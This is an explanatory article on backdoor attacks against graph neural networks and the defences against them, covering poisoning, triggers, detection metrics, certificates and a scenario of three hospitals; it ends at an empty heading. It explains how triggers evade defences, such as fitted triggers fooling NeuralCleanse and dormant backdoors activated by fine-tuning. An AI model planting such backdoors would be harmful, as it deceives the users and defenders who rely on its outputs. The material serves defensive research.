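# Defences against backdoors in graph neural networks: what they protect, what access they need and what they catch

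## Graph neural networks, backdoors and how defences are scored

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of objects, called nodes, and the connections between them, called edges. Molecules, payment records, social networks and citation records can all be represented as graphs. A GNN with a backdoor behaves normally until an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, and then it gives the attacker's answer. The survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (Yang, Li and Li, 2024) traces the risk to common practices of model owners, who outsource training to other companies, download models that strangers trained, or collect training data from the open internet. A defender has to find or disable the backdoor without knowing the pattern, and often without knowing whether a backdoor exists.

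### Graphs and message passing

A graph *G* = (*V*, *E*) has a set *V* of nodes and a set *E* of edges. The neighbours *N*(*v*) of a node *v* are the nodes that share an edge with it. In most graphs in this literature, each node *v* also has a list of numbers *x_v*, called node features, such as counts of the words in a research paper or measures of an account's activity.

A GNN turns these features into a representation of each node by message passing. At every layer, each node collects the current representations of its neighbours and combines them with its own. Yang, Li and Li write one step as

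$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l)} \cdot \phi\left(h_v^{(l)}, \{h_u^{(l)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)\right)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the representation of node *v* after *l* steps, starting from the node's features. The function φ combines the node with its neighbours, for instance by averaging. *W* is a matrix of weights that training adjusts, and σ is a fixed function, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

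Suppose node *v* has the single feature 1 and two neighbours, *a* with feature 2 and *b* with feature 6. Let φ be the average of a node and its neighbours, and let *W* equal 1. After one step, *v* has the value (1 + 2 + 6) / 3 = 3. If *a* has no neighbour except *v*, its value is (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5 after one step and (1.5 + 3) / 2 = 2.25 after two. The second value depends partly on *b*, which is two edges away from *a*. In a GNN with *K* layers, a node can influence only nodes up to *K* edges away.

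The model uses the finished node representations differently for each task. In graph classification, it pools them all and predicts one label for the whole graph. Jiang and Li (2022), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability*, give the examples of judging whether a molecule is toxic and whether a protein is an enzyme. In node classification, the model labels individual nodes within one large graph, for example by assigning a subject to each paper in a citation network. In link prediction, it uses the representations of two nodes to estimate whether an edge between them is likely to appear, which lets a social network suggest new contacts.

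The task determines what a poisoned sample looks like, which is one reason researchers classify defences by the part of the graph they protect. A graph classification dataset holds hundreds or thousands of small, separate graphs, and the attacker tampers with some of them. In node classification, the tampered nodes are in the same graph as the clean ones and exchange messages with them.

### How a poisoning backdoor works

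Most attackers plant a backdoor by poisoning, that is, by altering training data. They begin by selecting a share γ of the training samples, the poisoning rate. Into each selected sample they insert the trigger, the pattern that will later activate the backdoor, and they usually change the sample's label to the target label, the class they want the model to predict. Next comes training on the mixture of clean and poisoned samples. Because the trigger and the target label keep occurring together, the model learns a shortcut from one to the other. Activation follows once the model is in use: the attacker adds the trigger to a new input and receives the target label. If *x* is an input with true label *y*, Δ the trigger and $y_t$ the target label, the attacker wants

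$$\mathrm{GNN}(x + \Delta) = y_t \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{GNN}(x) = y$$

The second condition keeps the backdoor hidden. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, point out that an owner who saw poor accuracy on trusted data might never deploy the model. In one test case, they represented each Bitcoin transaction as a small graph of the transactions that exchanged money with it. They chose "licit" as the target label, so that the trigger would make the detector classify a fraudulent transaction as licit.

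Attackers usually poison a small share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training graphs by default, and Lin, Li and Wang (2024), in *MADE*, put the usual rate below 10%. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) reports that poisoning 1% of AIDS, a collection of molecular graphs, made the attack work on 97.8% of triggered inputs, and that raising the rate to 7% added only one percentage point. The share is even smaller in node classification. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, used 10 of the 2,708 papers in Cora, a citation network, as victim nodes (nodes to which the attacker attaches a trigger), and 565 of the 169,343 in OGB-arxiv, or less than 0.4% of each network.

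In node classification, the trigger works through message passing. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) explains that training on poisoned nodes forces the model to associate the target class with a trigger among a node's neighbours. In the example above, suppose the model assigns values over 5 to the target class. Node *v* has a value of 3, so it falls outside that class. If the attacker attaches a new node with feature 15, the value of *v* rises to (1 + 2 + 6 + 15) / 4 = 6, which puts it in the target class. The attacker could also leave the edges alone and raise the feature of *v* itself from 1 to 10, which gives (10 + 2 + 6) / 3 = 6.

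Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, derive a formula that covers both routes. For a simplified GNN without the function σ, the shift in the representation of node *v* after *l* steps is

$$\Delta h_v^{(l)} = \sum_u \left(\pi'^{(l)}_{vu} - \pi^{(l)}_{vu}\right) x_u + \sum_u \pi'^{(l)}_{vu}\, \Delta x_u$$

where $\pi_{vu}$ is the weight of node *u*'s features in the representation of *v* before the attack, $\pi'_{vu}$ is the same weight afterwards, and $\Delta x_u$ is any change to the features themselves. The first sum captures changes to edges and the second captures changes to features. Attaching the new node lowers the three old weights from 1/3 to 1/4 and gives the newcomer 1/4, so the first sum is −0.75 + 3.75 = 3 and the second is zero. Raising the feature of *v* leaves the weights as they were, and the whole shift of 3 comes from the second sum. A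 defence that examines only edges has nothing to find in that case.

Four terms for triggers and attacks recur in the literature:

- A **subgraph trigger** is a small group of nodes and edges that the attacker attaches to a node or writes over part of a graph.
- A **feature trigger** changes feature values and leaves every edge in place.
- An **in-distribution trigger** has features that closely resemble those of clean data, so a search for outliers tends to miss it.
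- A **clean-label attack** places the trigger only in samples that already belong to the target class and changes no labels.

The terms describe different properties, and one attack can combine several. Yang, Tang and colleagues, for example, built a clean-label attack whose trigger is a single node with in-distribution features. *A Clean-graph Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks with Poisoned Label Only* (2024) describes the reverse of a clean-label attack, in which the attacker changes only labels and the trigger is a feature pattern that some nodes already have.

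### Why graphs are harder to defend than images

Researchers studied backdoors in image classifiers first, and some of the protection available there does not carry over to graph neural networks. Jiang and Li point out that people can spot a wrong label by looking at a photograph or handwritten digit, but hardly anyone can tell from a molecule's nodes and edges that someone has changed its label from "toxic" to "harmless".

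Triggers also vary more in graphs than in images. A simple image trigger is a patch of pixels in a fixed position, but a graph has no coordinates and its nodes have no natural order. A graph trigger can have any number of nodes, sit anywhere and be sparse or dense, so a search for unusually dense subgraphs will miss the sparse ones. Yang, Tang and colleagues found that even a single attack method varied between datasets, learning to join its three-node trigger to the victim by one edge in Cora and by three in OGB-arxiv. Lin and colleagues add that an attacker can rewire edges without changing any features, which defeats detectors that inspect only features.

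Dataset size matters too, at least for graph classification. Lin and colleagues compare CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 60,000 images, with three graph datasets, AIDS (2,000 graphs), PROTEINS (1,113) and ENZYMES (600). A defender who wrongly discards 100 samples loses less than 0.2% of CIFAR-10 but a sixth of ENZYMES. Detection on small graph datasets therefore has to avoid flagging clean graphs as well as find the poisoned ones.

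This argument is weaker for node classification, where a single graph may have over 100,000 nodes. The difficulty there is that samples affect one another. In the two-step example, attaching the attacker's node to *v* changes the final value of node *a* from 2.25 to (1.5 + 6) / 2 = 3.75, even though nobody changed *a* itself. A clean node near a trigger can therefore look suspicious. Deleting a suspect node also changes the representations of the clean nodes around it, whereas deleting a picture from an image dataset leaves the other pictures unchanged.

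Linked nodes in a graph tend to have similar features, a property known as homophily. Lin and colleagues note that a defender can look for places where a trigger has disturbed this similarity.

### Measuring whether the attack still works

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label. Careful authors leave out inputs whose true label is already the target, since the model would be right to give them that label:

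$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs of other classes that receive the target label}}{\text{all triggered inputs of other classes}}$$

Excluding graphs that already belong to the target class can change the attack success rate (ASR) considerably. Suppose a test set has 100 triggered graphs, 50 of them truly in the target class, and the trigger makes the model assign 30 of the other 50 to that class. The ASR is 60%. If the model also labels the first 50 correctly and the tester counts them, the ASR rises to 80%.

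Nor is zero always the right benchmark. Zhang and colleagues measured how often graphs of other classes received the target label with and without an attack:

| Dataset | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger added | Backdoored model, trigger added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin (fraudulent transactions) | 40% | 51% | 78% |
| Twitter (fake accounts) | 19% | 24% | 82% |
| COLLAB (researchers' fields) | 25% | 52% | 75% |

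With only two classes, every mistake the clean model makes on a graph outside the target class counts towards the ASR. Adding the trigger causes further mistakes because it overwrites part of the graph. A defence that removed the Bitcoin backdoor completely but left the trigger in the test graphs could therefore be expected to have an ASR of about 51%.

A low ASR can also make a defence look better than it is, because the ASR falls even if a triggered node only moves from the target class to another wrong class. Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DMGNN*, criticise an earlier defence on these grounds, arguing that it cannot guarantee that poisoned nodes get their original labels back.

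Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model labels correctly. It is used to measure how much a defence harms performance on ordinary inputs. Many papers report a drop in clean accuracy, but they use different baselines. Attack papers such as *BadImplant* (2026) subtract the accuracy of the backdoored model from that of a clean one. A defence paper may compare the defended model with either the clean model or the backdoored one. Yang, Tang and colleagues report an average drop of 0.62 percentage points for their defence, from 69.45% for a model trained on clean data to 68.83%. That is still 0.94 points higher than the undefended, backdoored model's 67.89%.

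### Measuring detection

Detection needs other measures, because a detector sorts samples into suspect and clean. Precision is the share of flagged samples that really are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned samples that the detector flags. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

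Some authors report error rates instead. The false rejection rate is the share of clean samples that the detector flags. The false acceptance rate is the share of poisoned samples that it lets through, which equals one minus recall.

Accuracy, the share of all samples that the detector sorts correctly, is a poor guide because poisoned samples are rare. If 50 of 1,000 training graphs are poisoned, a detector that flags nothing has an accuracy of 95% and a recall of zero. A detector that flags 90 graphs, 40 of them poisoned, misses 10 poisoned graphs and raises 50 false alarms. Its accuracy is lower, at 94%, but its recall is 80%, its precision 44% and its F1 0.57. Its false rejection rate is only about 5%, even though more than half of the graphs it flags are clean. Downer, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training*, object that two earlier defences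 relied heavily on accuracy and at times had poor F1 scores. They use F1 for their own method.

Recall alone can also mislead, since a detector that flags every node scores 100%. Yang, Tang and colleagues tested a crude version of their defence that flags the highest-scoring 15% of nodes in PubMed, another citation network. It found 99% of the victim nodes, but its precision was 2%, or nearly fifty flagged nodes for each victim, and the ASR stayed at 35%. The full defence found 92% of the victims with 95% precision, and the ASR fell to 1%.

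Even accurate detection does not guarantee a low ASR. Yang, Tang and colleagues' full defence found about 95% of victim nodes and 91% of trigger nodes across their datasets and attacks. When they deleted the detected nodes and retrained the model in the ordinary way, the average ASR was still 66%. The model seems to need only a few surviving poisoned nodes to learn the trigger, which fits the very low poisoning rates that attackers need.

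All of these figures also depend on the attacks a researcher chooses to run. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, most of them tested on images. They found that these papers rarely tested clean-label attacks or attackers who knew the defence, and reported too little about how defences behave when there is no attack and every flag is a false alarm. That case matters to a defender with a real dataset, who does not know which samples are poisoned and so cannot compute ASR, precision or recall. Of the scores, such a defender can directly measure only clean accuracy, and only with a set of samples they already trust.

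## How defences are classified: the part of the graph protected and the access the defender has

A defender needs to see the training data to search it for triggers, and needs to be able to change the model's weights to train a backdoor out of it. The survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* by Yang and colleagues (first posted in June 2024, revised in January 2025) sorts defences by this kind of access, by the predictions they protect and by what they do. Its scheme supplies most of the vocabulary a reader needs, although the defences it lists fit the scheme poorly.

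### Level, capability and function

The level of a defence is the kind of prediction it protects: graph classification (graph level), node classification (node level) or link prediction (edge level).

A defender's capability is its access to the samples, the model or the training process. A defender with access to samples can inspect or alter graphs and nodes. One with access to the model can read its weights and the representations it computes, and one with access to training can change how the model learns. A defender can have one kind of access without the others. For example, a company that downloads a trained model has its weights but may never see the data it was trained on.

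Yang and colleagues also use three broader terms, which they apply to attackers as well as defenders:

- A **white-box** defender has complete knowledge of the model, including its architecture, its parameters (the weights and other numbers set in training) and how it was trained. Such a defender can examine the training data and source code, study the weights, and retrain on data known to be clean.
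- A **black-box** defender works mainly from inputs and outputs. The options are to watch for odd predictions, run statistical tests for triggers and clean the data strictly.
- A **grey-box** defender has partial access, for example some knowledge of the architecture or a limited view of the training process.

The grey-box category is wide enough to include both a defender who knows only how many layers the model has and one who can fine-tune it, meaning continue its training to adjust the weights. Only the second can repair the model. A list of what the defender can access is therefore more useful for choosing a defence than a white-box, grey-box or black-box label.

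Finally, the scheme classifies defences by function. The survey defines detection as establishing whether a suspect model has a backdoor. Sample filtering removes the malicious parts of input samples so that the trigger never takes effect. Mitigation removes the backdoor from the model, using the available samples and the backdoored model.

NeuralCleanse, a tool from image research, is an example of detection in this sense. It searches for the smallest change to an input that makes the model give a wrong label, since a backdoor tends to make that change unusually small. The defender uses it to test whether the model has a backdoor, and needs no poisoned samples to do so. Downer and colleagues write that NeuralCleanse struggled to tell clean GNNs from backdoored ones when researchers adapted it to graphs.

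### Three entries, all at graph level

Three levels and three functions make nine combinations. The survey's table of defences has three entries, and all of them are at graph level:

- **BloGBaD**, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Black-Box Graph Backdoor Defense*, cleans suspicious features out of test graphs and then fine-tunes the model. The table lists its requirements as access to samples and to training.
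- **The explainability defence of Jiang and Li** measures how strongly a prediction depends on one subgraph, and deletes edges from graphs that score too high. It needs samples and the model.
- **The detector of Downer and colleagues** combines several measures of a graph and its explanation to flag poisoned graphs. It also needs samples and the model.

Yang, Li and colleagues later rewrote the survey for a journal on vehicle technology, as *Exploring Graph Neural Backdoors in Vehicular Networks* (2025). This version treats vehicles and roadside equipment as nodes, and the roads or radio links between them as edges. It keeps the same definitions of white-, grey- and black-box defence, and discusses the same three defence methods plus one more, QPCert.

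QPCert produces certificates, which are proofs that no attack within stated limits could have changed a given prediction. Such a proof is hard to obtain because the attacker chooses part of the training data, so the proof must cover every model that any permitted poisoning could have produced. QPCert relies on a result that very wide neural networks behave in training like support vector machines, a simpler type of classifier. The solution of a support vector machine satisfies a known set of conditions, which QPCert uses in place of the training run. This reduces the task to one optimisation problem, a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve.

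A certificate fits none of the three functions, because it does not establish whether a model has a backdoor, filter anything or repair anything. QPCert also concerns attacks on node features within one given graph, so it belongs at node level, where the earlier table has no entries.

In the vehicular version, Yang and colleagues also compare the strengths of defences using a second grouping, which replaces detection, filtering and mitigation with sample detection and filtering, robust training, and pruning of the model's weights. They judge that filtering is simple but weak against subtle triggers, that robust training takes a lot of computation and can lower clean accuracy, and that heavy pruning can damage the model's ordinary performance. They offer no measurements for these judgements, and they add that nobody had yet applied weight pruning to backdoors in GNNs.

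### Where the methods do not fit the scheme

The clearest mismatch is in detection, which the survey defines as judging a model. None of the three entries in the original table does this. Jiang and Li score each graph that arrives for classification, Downer and colleagues score training graphs, and BloGBaD looks for poisoned nodes inside test graphs. By the survey's definition, these are sample filtering and one case of mitigation, so the table fills two of the nine combinations and has no entries for detection.

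A defender cannot easily tell from flagged samples whether the model has a backdoor. Suppose a sample detector wrongly flags 5% of clean graphs. It will flag about 50 of 1,000 clean training graphs, the same number an attacker would poison at a rate of 5%, so the count alone does not show whether there was an attack. The defender would have to know the detector's usual false alarm rate on similar data, or inspect the flagged graphs for a shared pattern. For this reason, "sample detection" and "model detection" are safer terms than "detection" alone.

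The survey also misclassifies the work of Downer and colleagues. Yang and colleagues describe it as a search for harmful segments in test graphs, but Downer and colleagues say they aim to find backdoored samples among the training graphs, and they assume that the defender has the training set. Someone choosing a defence could wrongly conclude from the survey that the method was designed for users such as a hospital that has downloaded a model but has no training data.

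*Black-Box Graph Backdoor Defense* describes BloGBaD as a black-box method that eliminates the backdoor without information about the model's parameters and without the training dataset, but the method's second phase fine-tunes the model. Ordinary fine-tuning calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the errors and adjusts the weights accordingly. Someone who can only send graphs and read the answers cannot do that. The claim makes sense if it means that the defender need not study the weights, but the defender must still be able to change them.

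The survey's table lists access to training among BloGBaD's requirements. By the survey's definitions, that makes the whole method grey-box, although its first phase, which filters test graphs, could run under black-box conditions. *Defense-as-a-Service* (2024) also describes existing graph defences as not strictly black-box, and notes that BloGBaD uses the model's structure for fine-tuning. It proposes GraphProt, which uses only the input graph and the model's outputs. Xiao Yang is the first author of the survey and of the papers on both defences, and the survey still lists black-box detection and mitigation as problems for future research.

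Several defences are missing from the table. Guan, Du and Liu (2023) published *XGBD*, a graph-level detector of poisoned training graphs, ten months before the survey first appeared. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, also from 2023, tested its attack against a node-level defence that cuts edges between dissimilar nodes, but the survey covers the paper only as an attack. Sui and colleagues and Lin and colleagues published their defences in October and November 2024, in time for the survey's revision. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) published *DShield* too late for the revision. *DShield* defends node classification against both clean-label attacks and dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker changes the labels of poisoned samples. The table's node-level row is therefore empty more because of what the survey covers than because of a lack of node-level defences.

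### Distinctions the scheme leaves out

Two defences can share a level, a capability and a function and still suit different defenders. One reason is that some methods examine the training data before the model is deployed, while others examine each input after deployment.

A defender who examines training data sees many poisoned samples at once and can look for what they have in common. At test time, triggered graphs may arrive one at a time, months apart. A triggered graph missed at test time produces one wrong answer, but poisoned graphs missed before training can leave a backdoor that works on every later input. False alarms are more serious at test time, when they mean altering or rejecting a real customer's or patient's graph, than before training, when each one loses a single sample.

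Defences also differ in whether they need a clean validation set, a small set of samples that the defender trusts. The survey's "sample" capability does not distinguish trusted samples from suspect ones. Jiang and Li need a trusted set to choose their threshold, and Downer and colleagues need one for validation. Guan and colleagues argue that having such a set is not always realistic, and they designed their detector to use only the suspect training data.

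A simple calculation shows what the trusted set contributes. Jiang and Li place their threshold at the highest score among the trusted graphs. If there are *n* of these, and a new clean graph comes from the same source, each of the *n* + 1 graphs is equally likely to have the highest score. The chance that the new graph crosses the threshold is then

$$P(\text{false alarm}) = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 50 trusted graphs, that is about 2%. With nine, it is 10%.

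The trusted graphs must be clean, so a defender cannot draw them at random from the suspect dataset without checking them. If 5% of a large dataset is poisoned, the chance that 50 randomly chosen graphs are all clean is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. A single triggered graph among them could raise the threshold enough to let other triggered graphs through. Someone has to check the trusted graphs independently, and for molecules that may mean repeating laboratory work.

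The survey's levels also don't distinguish defences by which part of the graph they remove. Jiang and Li protect the label of a whole graph by deleting edges, and a node-level defence may also delete edges to protect a node. The survey uses "edge-level" to mean a defence for link prediction, not any defence that deletes edges. The vehicular version describes two attacks on link prediction but no defence against them.

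The amount of clean information that survives depends on what the defender removes. In the earlier message-passing example, cutting the edge to the attacker's node restores the original value of *v*, whereas deleting *v* would discard a real node. Against a feature trigger, the defender would have to repair the feature or discard the node.

Lin and colleagues use two of these distinctions to compare their defence, MADE, with three methods developed for other kinds of data. They ask whether each method can work from the training set alone, and whether it finds poisoned instances, poisoned subgraphs or both. Fine-tuning and Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which removes suspect units from a network, need more than the training set and find neither. Anti-Backdoor Learning, a training procedure designed to isolate poisoned samples, uses only the training set and finds poisoned instances but not subgraphs.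 MADE also uses only the training set, and finds both. Finding poisoned subgraphs is important for small datasets, because a defender who can remove the trigger does not have to discard the whole graph.

The following table applies these distinctions to five defences, all of which protect the labels of whole graphs.

| Defence | When it acts | Data it needs | Access to a model | What the defender removes or changes |
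|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Li | Test time | Incoming graphs and a small clean validation set | Outputs, and usually internals for the explanation tool | Edges of suspect graphs |
| Guan and colleagues | On the training data | Full training set | Defender trains a separate detector model | Whole training graphs |
| BloGBaD | Test time, followed by fine-tuning | Test graphs | Ability to fine-tune | Trigger features, then the model's weights |
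| Downer and colleagues | On the training data | Training set and clean validation graphs | Outputs and internals for the explanation tool | Whole training graphs |
| *Defense-as-a-Service* | Test time | Incoming graphs | Outputs only | Suspect parts of incoming graphs |

### Three hospitals with different access

Suppose three hospitals each represent a patient's record as a small graph of diagnoses, drugs and test results, and use a GNN to label patients as high or low risk. An attacker has chosen "low risk" as the target label and can insert a few entries into some records. The first hospital trains its own model, the second downloads one, and the third pays to use one through an online service.

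The hospital that trains its own model on records pooled with other institutions is a white-box defender and can use all three functions. It can screen the pooled records before training, using Guan and colleagues' method if it has no trusted records, or Downer and colleagues' method if its doctors have checked some. It can also test the finished model for a backdoor, retrain it, and filter new patients' records as they arrive. Screening alone may not be enough, since a few poisoned records that it misses may still plant the backdoor. The hospital can also change how the model learns from the remaining records, which is its main advantage.

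The hospital that downloads a model has the weights but not the training data, so it counts as a grey-box defender and cannot use methods that search the training set. It can still filter incoming records as Jiang and Li do, if it has some trusted records of its own. It can also look for a backdoor in the model, though NeuralCleanse's poor results on graphs suggest the answer may be unreliable. For mitigation, it can fine-tune the model on trusted records.

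Fine-tuning could also activate a "dormant" backdoor, which Yang and colleagues propose as a subject for research but have not demonstrated on graphs. The attacker ties the trigger to a representation inside the model, then removes the target class from the output layer before releasing the model. The backdoor does nothing until a user fine-tunes the model for a task that includes that class. If the second hospital downloaded such a model and fine-tuned it to predict patient risk, that training would activate the backdoor. Testing the model only on arrival would miss this, so the hospital should test again after fine-tuning.

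The hospital that pays for a service is a black-box defender, and the function it can most easily perform is sample filtering. It can clean each record with GraphProt or the first phase of BloGBaD before sending it. Jiang and Li's method is harder to use. Its score depends on how far the predicted probability falls when the defender removes part of the graph, so the service would have to return probabilities as well as labels. The defender must also find out which edges matter, and many explanation tools need access to the model's internals to do this. A crude substitute is to delete one edge at a time and query the service again. This takes 38 queries for a record with 37 edges, including one for the intact record, and may miss a trigger whose edges have an effect only in combination.

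The survey describes judging the service's model from outside as a problem still under research. Yang and colleagues suggest using queries to reconstruct possible triggers, then checking statistically whether any of them is an outlier. If the hospital found a backdoor this way, it could not alter the provider's model, but it could stop using the service or, as Yang and colleagues also suggest, train a replacement on the service's answers, hoping the replacement learns the ordinary task without the backdoor.

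To train the replacement, the hospital would need to send the service graphs that don't contain the trigger, or the new model would learn the backdoor from the service's answers. The same survey describes copying a model through repeated queries as model stealing, and says providers can counter it by making answers less consistent when a user appears to be probing the model. Unless the provider had agreed in advance, a hospital building a clean replacement could set off that protection and end up training on deliberately degraded answers.

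## 2020 to 2022: the first attacks and the defences borrowed from other fields

The researchers who built the first backdoors for graph neural networks also ran the first tests of defences against them. Nobody had yet designed a defence for graphs, so they borrowed three methods: a search for unusually dense subgraphs, the NeuralCleanse test from image recognition, and a voting scheme with a mathematical guarantee.

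### Fixed triggers and fitted triggers

Zhang and colleagues, who first posted their attack in June 2020, use a small random subgraph as the trigger. The attacker picks some of a graph's nodes at random and replaces the connections among them with those of the trigger, so the graph gains no nodes. By default the trigger has 20% as many nodes as the average graph in the dataset, which is 3 nodes for Bitcoin, 13 for Twitter and 15 for COLLAB. The attacker must tamper with training data but doesn't need to know anything about the model.

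The trigger does not have to be the same in every graph. When Zhang and colleagues drew a new random trigger for each Twitter graph, keeping only its size and density constant, the attack success rate was 81%, compared with 82% for a fixed trigger. A defender who searches the training data for one repeated subgraph could therefore miss the attack.

Xi and colleagues' Graph Trojaning Attack (GTA) fits a trigger to each graph. *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* (Yang, De Vel and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. The attacker trains a second neural network together with the GNN to generate a subgraph for each input. The training keeps the representations of clean graphs close to those a clean model would compute, and pushes the representations of triggered graphs towards those of the target class. The triggers have the same number of nodes but different structures. GTA's attacker needs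 control of a model, unlike Zhang and colleagues' attacker.

### Searching for dense subgraphs

The density of a subgraph is the share of its node pairs that an edge connects. For *t* nodes and *e* edges, it is

$$\rho = \frac{2e}{t(t-1)}$$

A trigger in which every node connects to every other has a density of 1 and would stand out in a sparse graph. Zhang and colleagues' default trigger has an expected density of 0.8, while the average graph has a density of 0.34 in Bitcoin, 0.52 in Twitter and 0.51 in COLLAB. The difference looks large enough for a defence to exploit.

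One defence tested in this period used an existing algorithm to find a dense subgraph of a given size, then deleted that subgraph's edges. The algorithm was given the trigger's exact size, which a real defender would not know.

| Dataset | Triggers found | Clean accuracy of the backdoored model, before and after | ASR, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 13% | 70%, 53% | 78%, 71% |
| Twitter | 5% | 69%, 58% | 82%, 77% |
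| COLLAB | 2% | 75%, 59% | 75%, 74% |

The best detection rate was only 13%, and the deletions lowered clean accuracy more than they weakened the attack. The Bitcoin test set is split evenly between two classes, so 53% is barely better than random guessing.

This is probably because a graph's average density is a poor guide to how dense its densest part is. COLLAB's edges connect researchers who have worked together, so a team that wrote one paper forms a fully connected group, which is denser than the trigger. In Bitcoin, where the trigger has three nodes, any triangle of transactions is at least as dense. The search finds these ordinary clusters first, and deleting them removes information the model needs.

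An attacker can also use a sparser trigger. Zhang and colleagues set the trigger's density to 0.3 and deleted edges from the Twitter graphs to vary their average density from 0.1 to 0.5. The attack weakened as the graphs became denser, with an extra dip where the two densities matched, but it still worked when the trigger was sparser than the graph around it. Random triggers also worked better than triggers built to imitate natural networks, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the imitations look too much like parts of clean graphs. This suggests that a trigger has to be unusual but not necessarily dense.

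### Testing the model with NeuralCleanse

NeuralCleanse tests the model instead of the graphs, by looking for an unusually small change that forces a wrong label. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, reason that if adding a trigger $T_t$ sends any input to class *t*, the smallest change that sends every input to *t* cannot be larger than the trigger. Writing $\delta_{\forall \to i}$ for the smallest change that moves all inputs into class *i*, they expect a backdoored model to satisfy

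$$\delta_{\forall \to t} \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_{\forall \to i}$$

The defender repeats the search for each class and checks whether one result is far smaller than the rest. This requires the trained model and some correctly labelled samples.

Xi and colleagues adapted the method to graphs by searching for a subgraph to substitute into each input. They measured the size of a substitution by how much the features of the new nodes differed from those of the nodes they replaced. They then tested whether reaching the target class took significantly smaller substitutions than reaching the other class, using 100 graphs from each class of a two-class toxicity dataset.

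The results depended on how far the attacker had fitted the triggers to each graph. For two simpler versions of GTA, in which every trigger had the same structure, the costs were consistent with a backdoor. For the full version, which fits both structure and features to each graph, the statistical test ruled out a lower cost for the target class, just as it did for a clean model. Yang, De Vel and colleagues summarise the costs as much the same in clean and backdoored models.

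Fitted triggers break the assumption behind the inequality, because each graph can have its own shortcut and no single small pattern has to work on all of them. The number of classes probably matters as well. Wang and colleagues assume that most classes are uninfected, so that an infected one stands out. With two classes, each cost can be compared with only one other, and Xi and colleagues found that the two costs differed even in a clean model. The test doesn't reduce clean accuracy, since it doesn't change the model, but a defender who trusted the result would deploy the backdoored model.

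### Voting over random samples of a graph

Randomised smoothing is meant to make a trigger harmless without finding it. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of an input, has the model label each copy, and takes the most common label. Many versions alter the copies by adding random noise. Zhang and colleagues instead chose a version that deletes information, because a pair of nodes is either connected or not, and because noise-based guarantees against image backdoors had proved weak.

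Levine and Feizi (2019) had developed this version for images in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. Their classifier used only 45 of the 784 pixels in each copy of a handwritten digit, yet labelled about 97% of digits correctly. For the median digit, they could prove that changing up to eight pixels would not alter the predicted label.

Zhang and colleagues call their graph version randomised subsampling. It has four steps:

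1. List all pairs of nodes in the test graph and record whether an edge connects each pair. A graph with *n* nodes has *s* = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.
2. Choose *z* pairs at random, by default 10% of them. Keep their edges, delete all others, and recalculate any features that depend on edges, such as a node's number of neighbours.
3. Repeat the second step to make *d* sampled graphs, by default 100.
4. Have the GNN label every sampled graph, and return the majority label.

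The guarantee follows from counting the samples that miss the trigger. A trigger with *T* nodes can change at most *T*(*T* − 1)/2 pairs. If a sample contains none of those pairs, it is the same graph with or without the trigger, so it receives the same label. The chance that a sample misses them all is

$$q = \binom{s - T(T-1)/2}{z} \Big/ \binom{s}{z}$$

Let *p* be the chance that a random sample of the clean graph receives the majority label. The trigger can affect at most a share 1 − *q* of the samples. Even if it turned every one of those against the majority label, that label would keep a share of at least *p* − (1 − *q*). It is sure to win if this is more than one half, which gives the condition

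$$q > 1.5 - p$$

The largest *T* that satisfies the condition is the certified trigger size. The defender can only estimate *p* from the votes, so Zhang and colleagues use a lower bound on *p* that holds with 99.9% confidence.

The certified sizes are small, at most three nodes for an average Twitter graph. Such a graph has 63 nodes and 1,953 pairs of nodes, and each sample keeps 196 of those pairs. If all 100 votes agree, the lower bound on *p* is 0.933, so *q* must exceed 0.567. A three-node trigger changes at most three pairs, which leaves *q* at about 0.73. A four-node trigger can change six, which lowers *q* to about 0.53, below the threshold. More votes could raise the certified size only to four nodes, even if *p* were known to be 1.

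The default Twitter trigger has 13 nodes and 78 pairs of nodes, and fewer than one sample in 4,000 would contain none of those pairs. To certify a trigger of that size, the defender could keep at most 13 of the 1,953 pairs in each sample. That would leave about seven edges, too few for a GNN to learn much about the account. Zhang and colleagues report that every Twitter test graph had a certified size below 10% of the average number of nodes.

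The certificate guarantees only that a trigger added at test time will not change the predicted label, which may already be wrong. For example, a model that gave every sample the target label would have unanimous votes and therefore the largest possible certificate. The certificate also applies only to a model that has already been backdoored, whereas QPCert's certificates cover the poisoning of the training data.

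Something close to this happened when Zhang and colleagues trained the GNN on whole Twitter graphs and then used it to label sampled ones. Clean accuracy was 48%, no better than guessing between the two classes, and the ASR was 97%. The model had not been trained on graphs with 90% of their pairs blanked out. Training it on sampled graphs as well raised clean accuracy to 71% and cut the ASR to 35%. Adding the trigger to a clean model's inputs gives an ASR of 24% on this dataset, so the defence had removed most of the backdoor's effect. The voting needs only a model's outputs, but the defender must also control training to get this result.

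### Where voting worked and where it failed

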